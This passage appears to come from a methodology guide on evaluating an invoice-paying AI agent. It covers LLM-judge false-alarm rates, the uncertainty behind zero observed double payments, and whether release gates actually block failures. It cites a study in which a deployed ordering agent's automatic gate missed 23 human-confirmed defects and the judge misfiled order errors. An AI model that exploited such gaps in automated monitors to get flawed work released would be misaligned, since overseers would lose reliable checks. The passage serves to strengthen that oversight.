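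Judges' false alarms accumulate across checks, as they do across repeated trials, so the report should also give a pass-all rate for the code checks alone.

The zero for double payments also needs an explanation, because no failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. For a company with 10,000 invoices a month, that rate would mean 150 double payments a month. The results of the 40 timeout tests should be reported alongside the zero.

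For live invoices, the report should give the share that the judge flagged and the corrected estimate of the failure rate with its interval, for example "10.5% flagged, estimated failure rate 10%, 95% interval 0% to 20%". Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's error rates, the number of labels and whether the evaluator measured those rates separately for each version. With an interval this wide, the company should not claim that a new version has fewer failures.

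The team also has to make sure that a blocking failure stops the release. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted possible bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The judge's rubric also had no category for errors in the order itself, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The invoice team can test for both problems by running a seeded double payment and a wrongly paid dispute through the whole system and checking that each appears under the right failure mode and stops the release.
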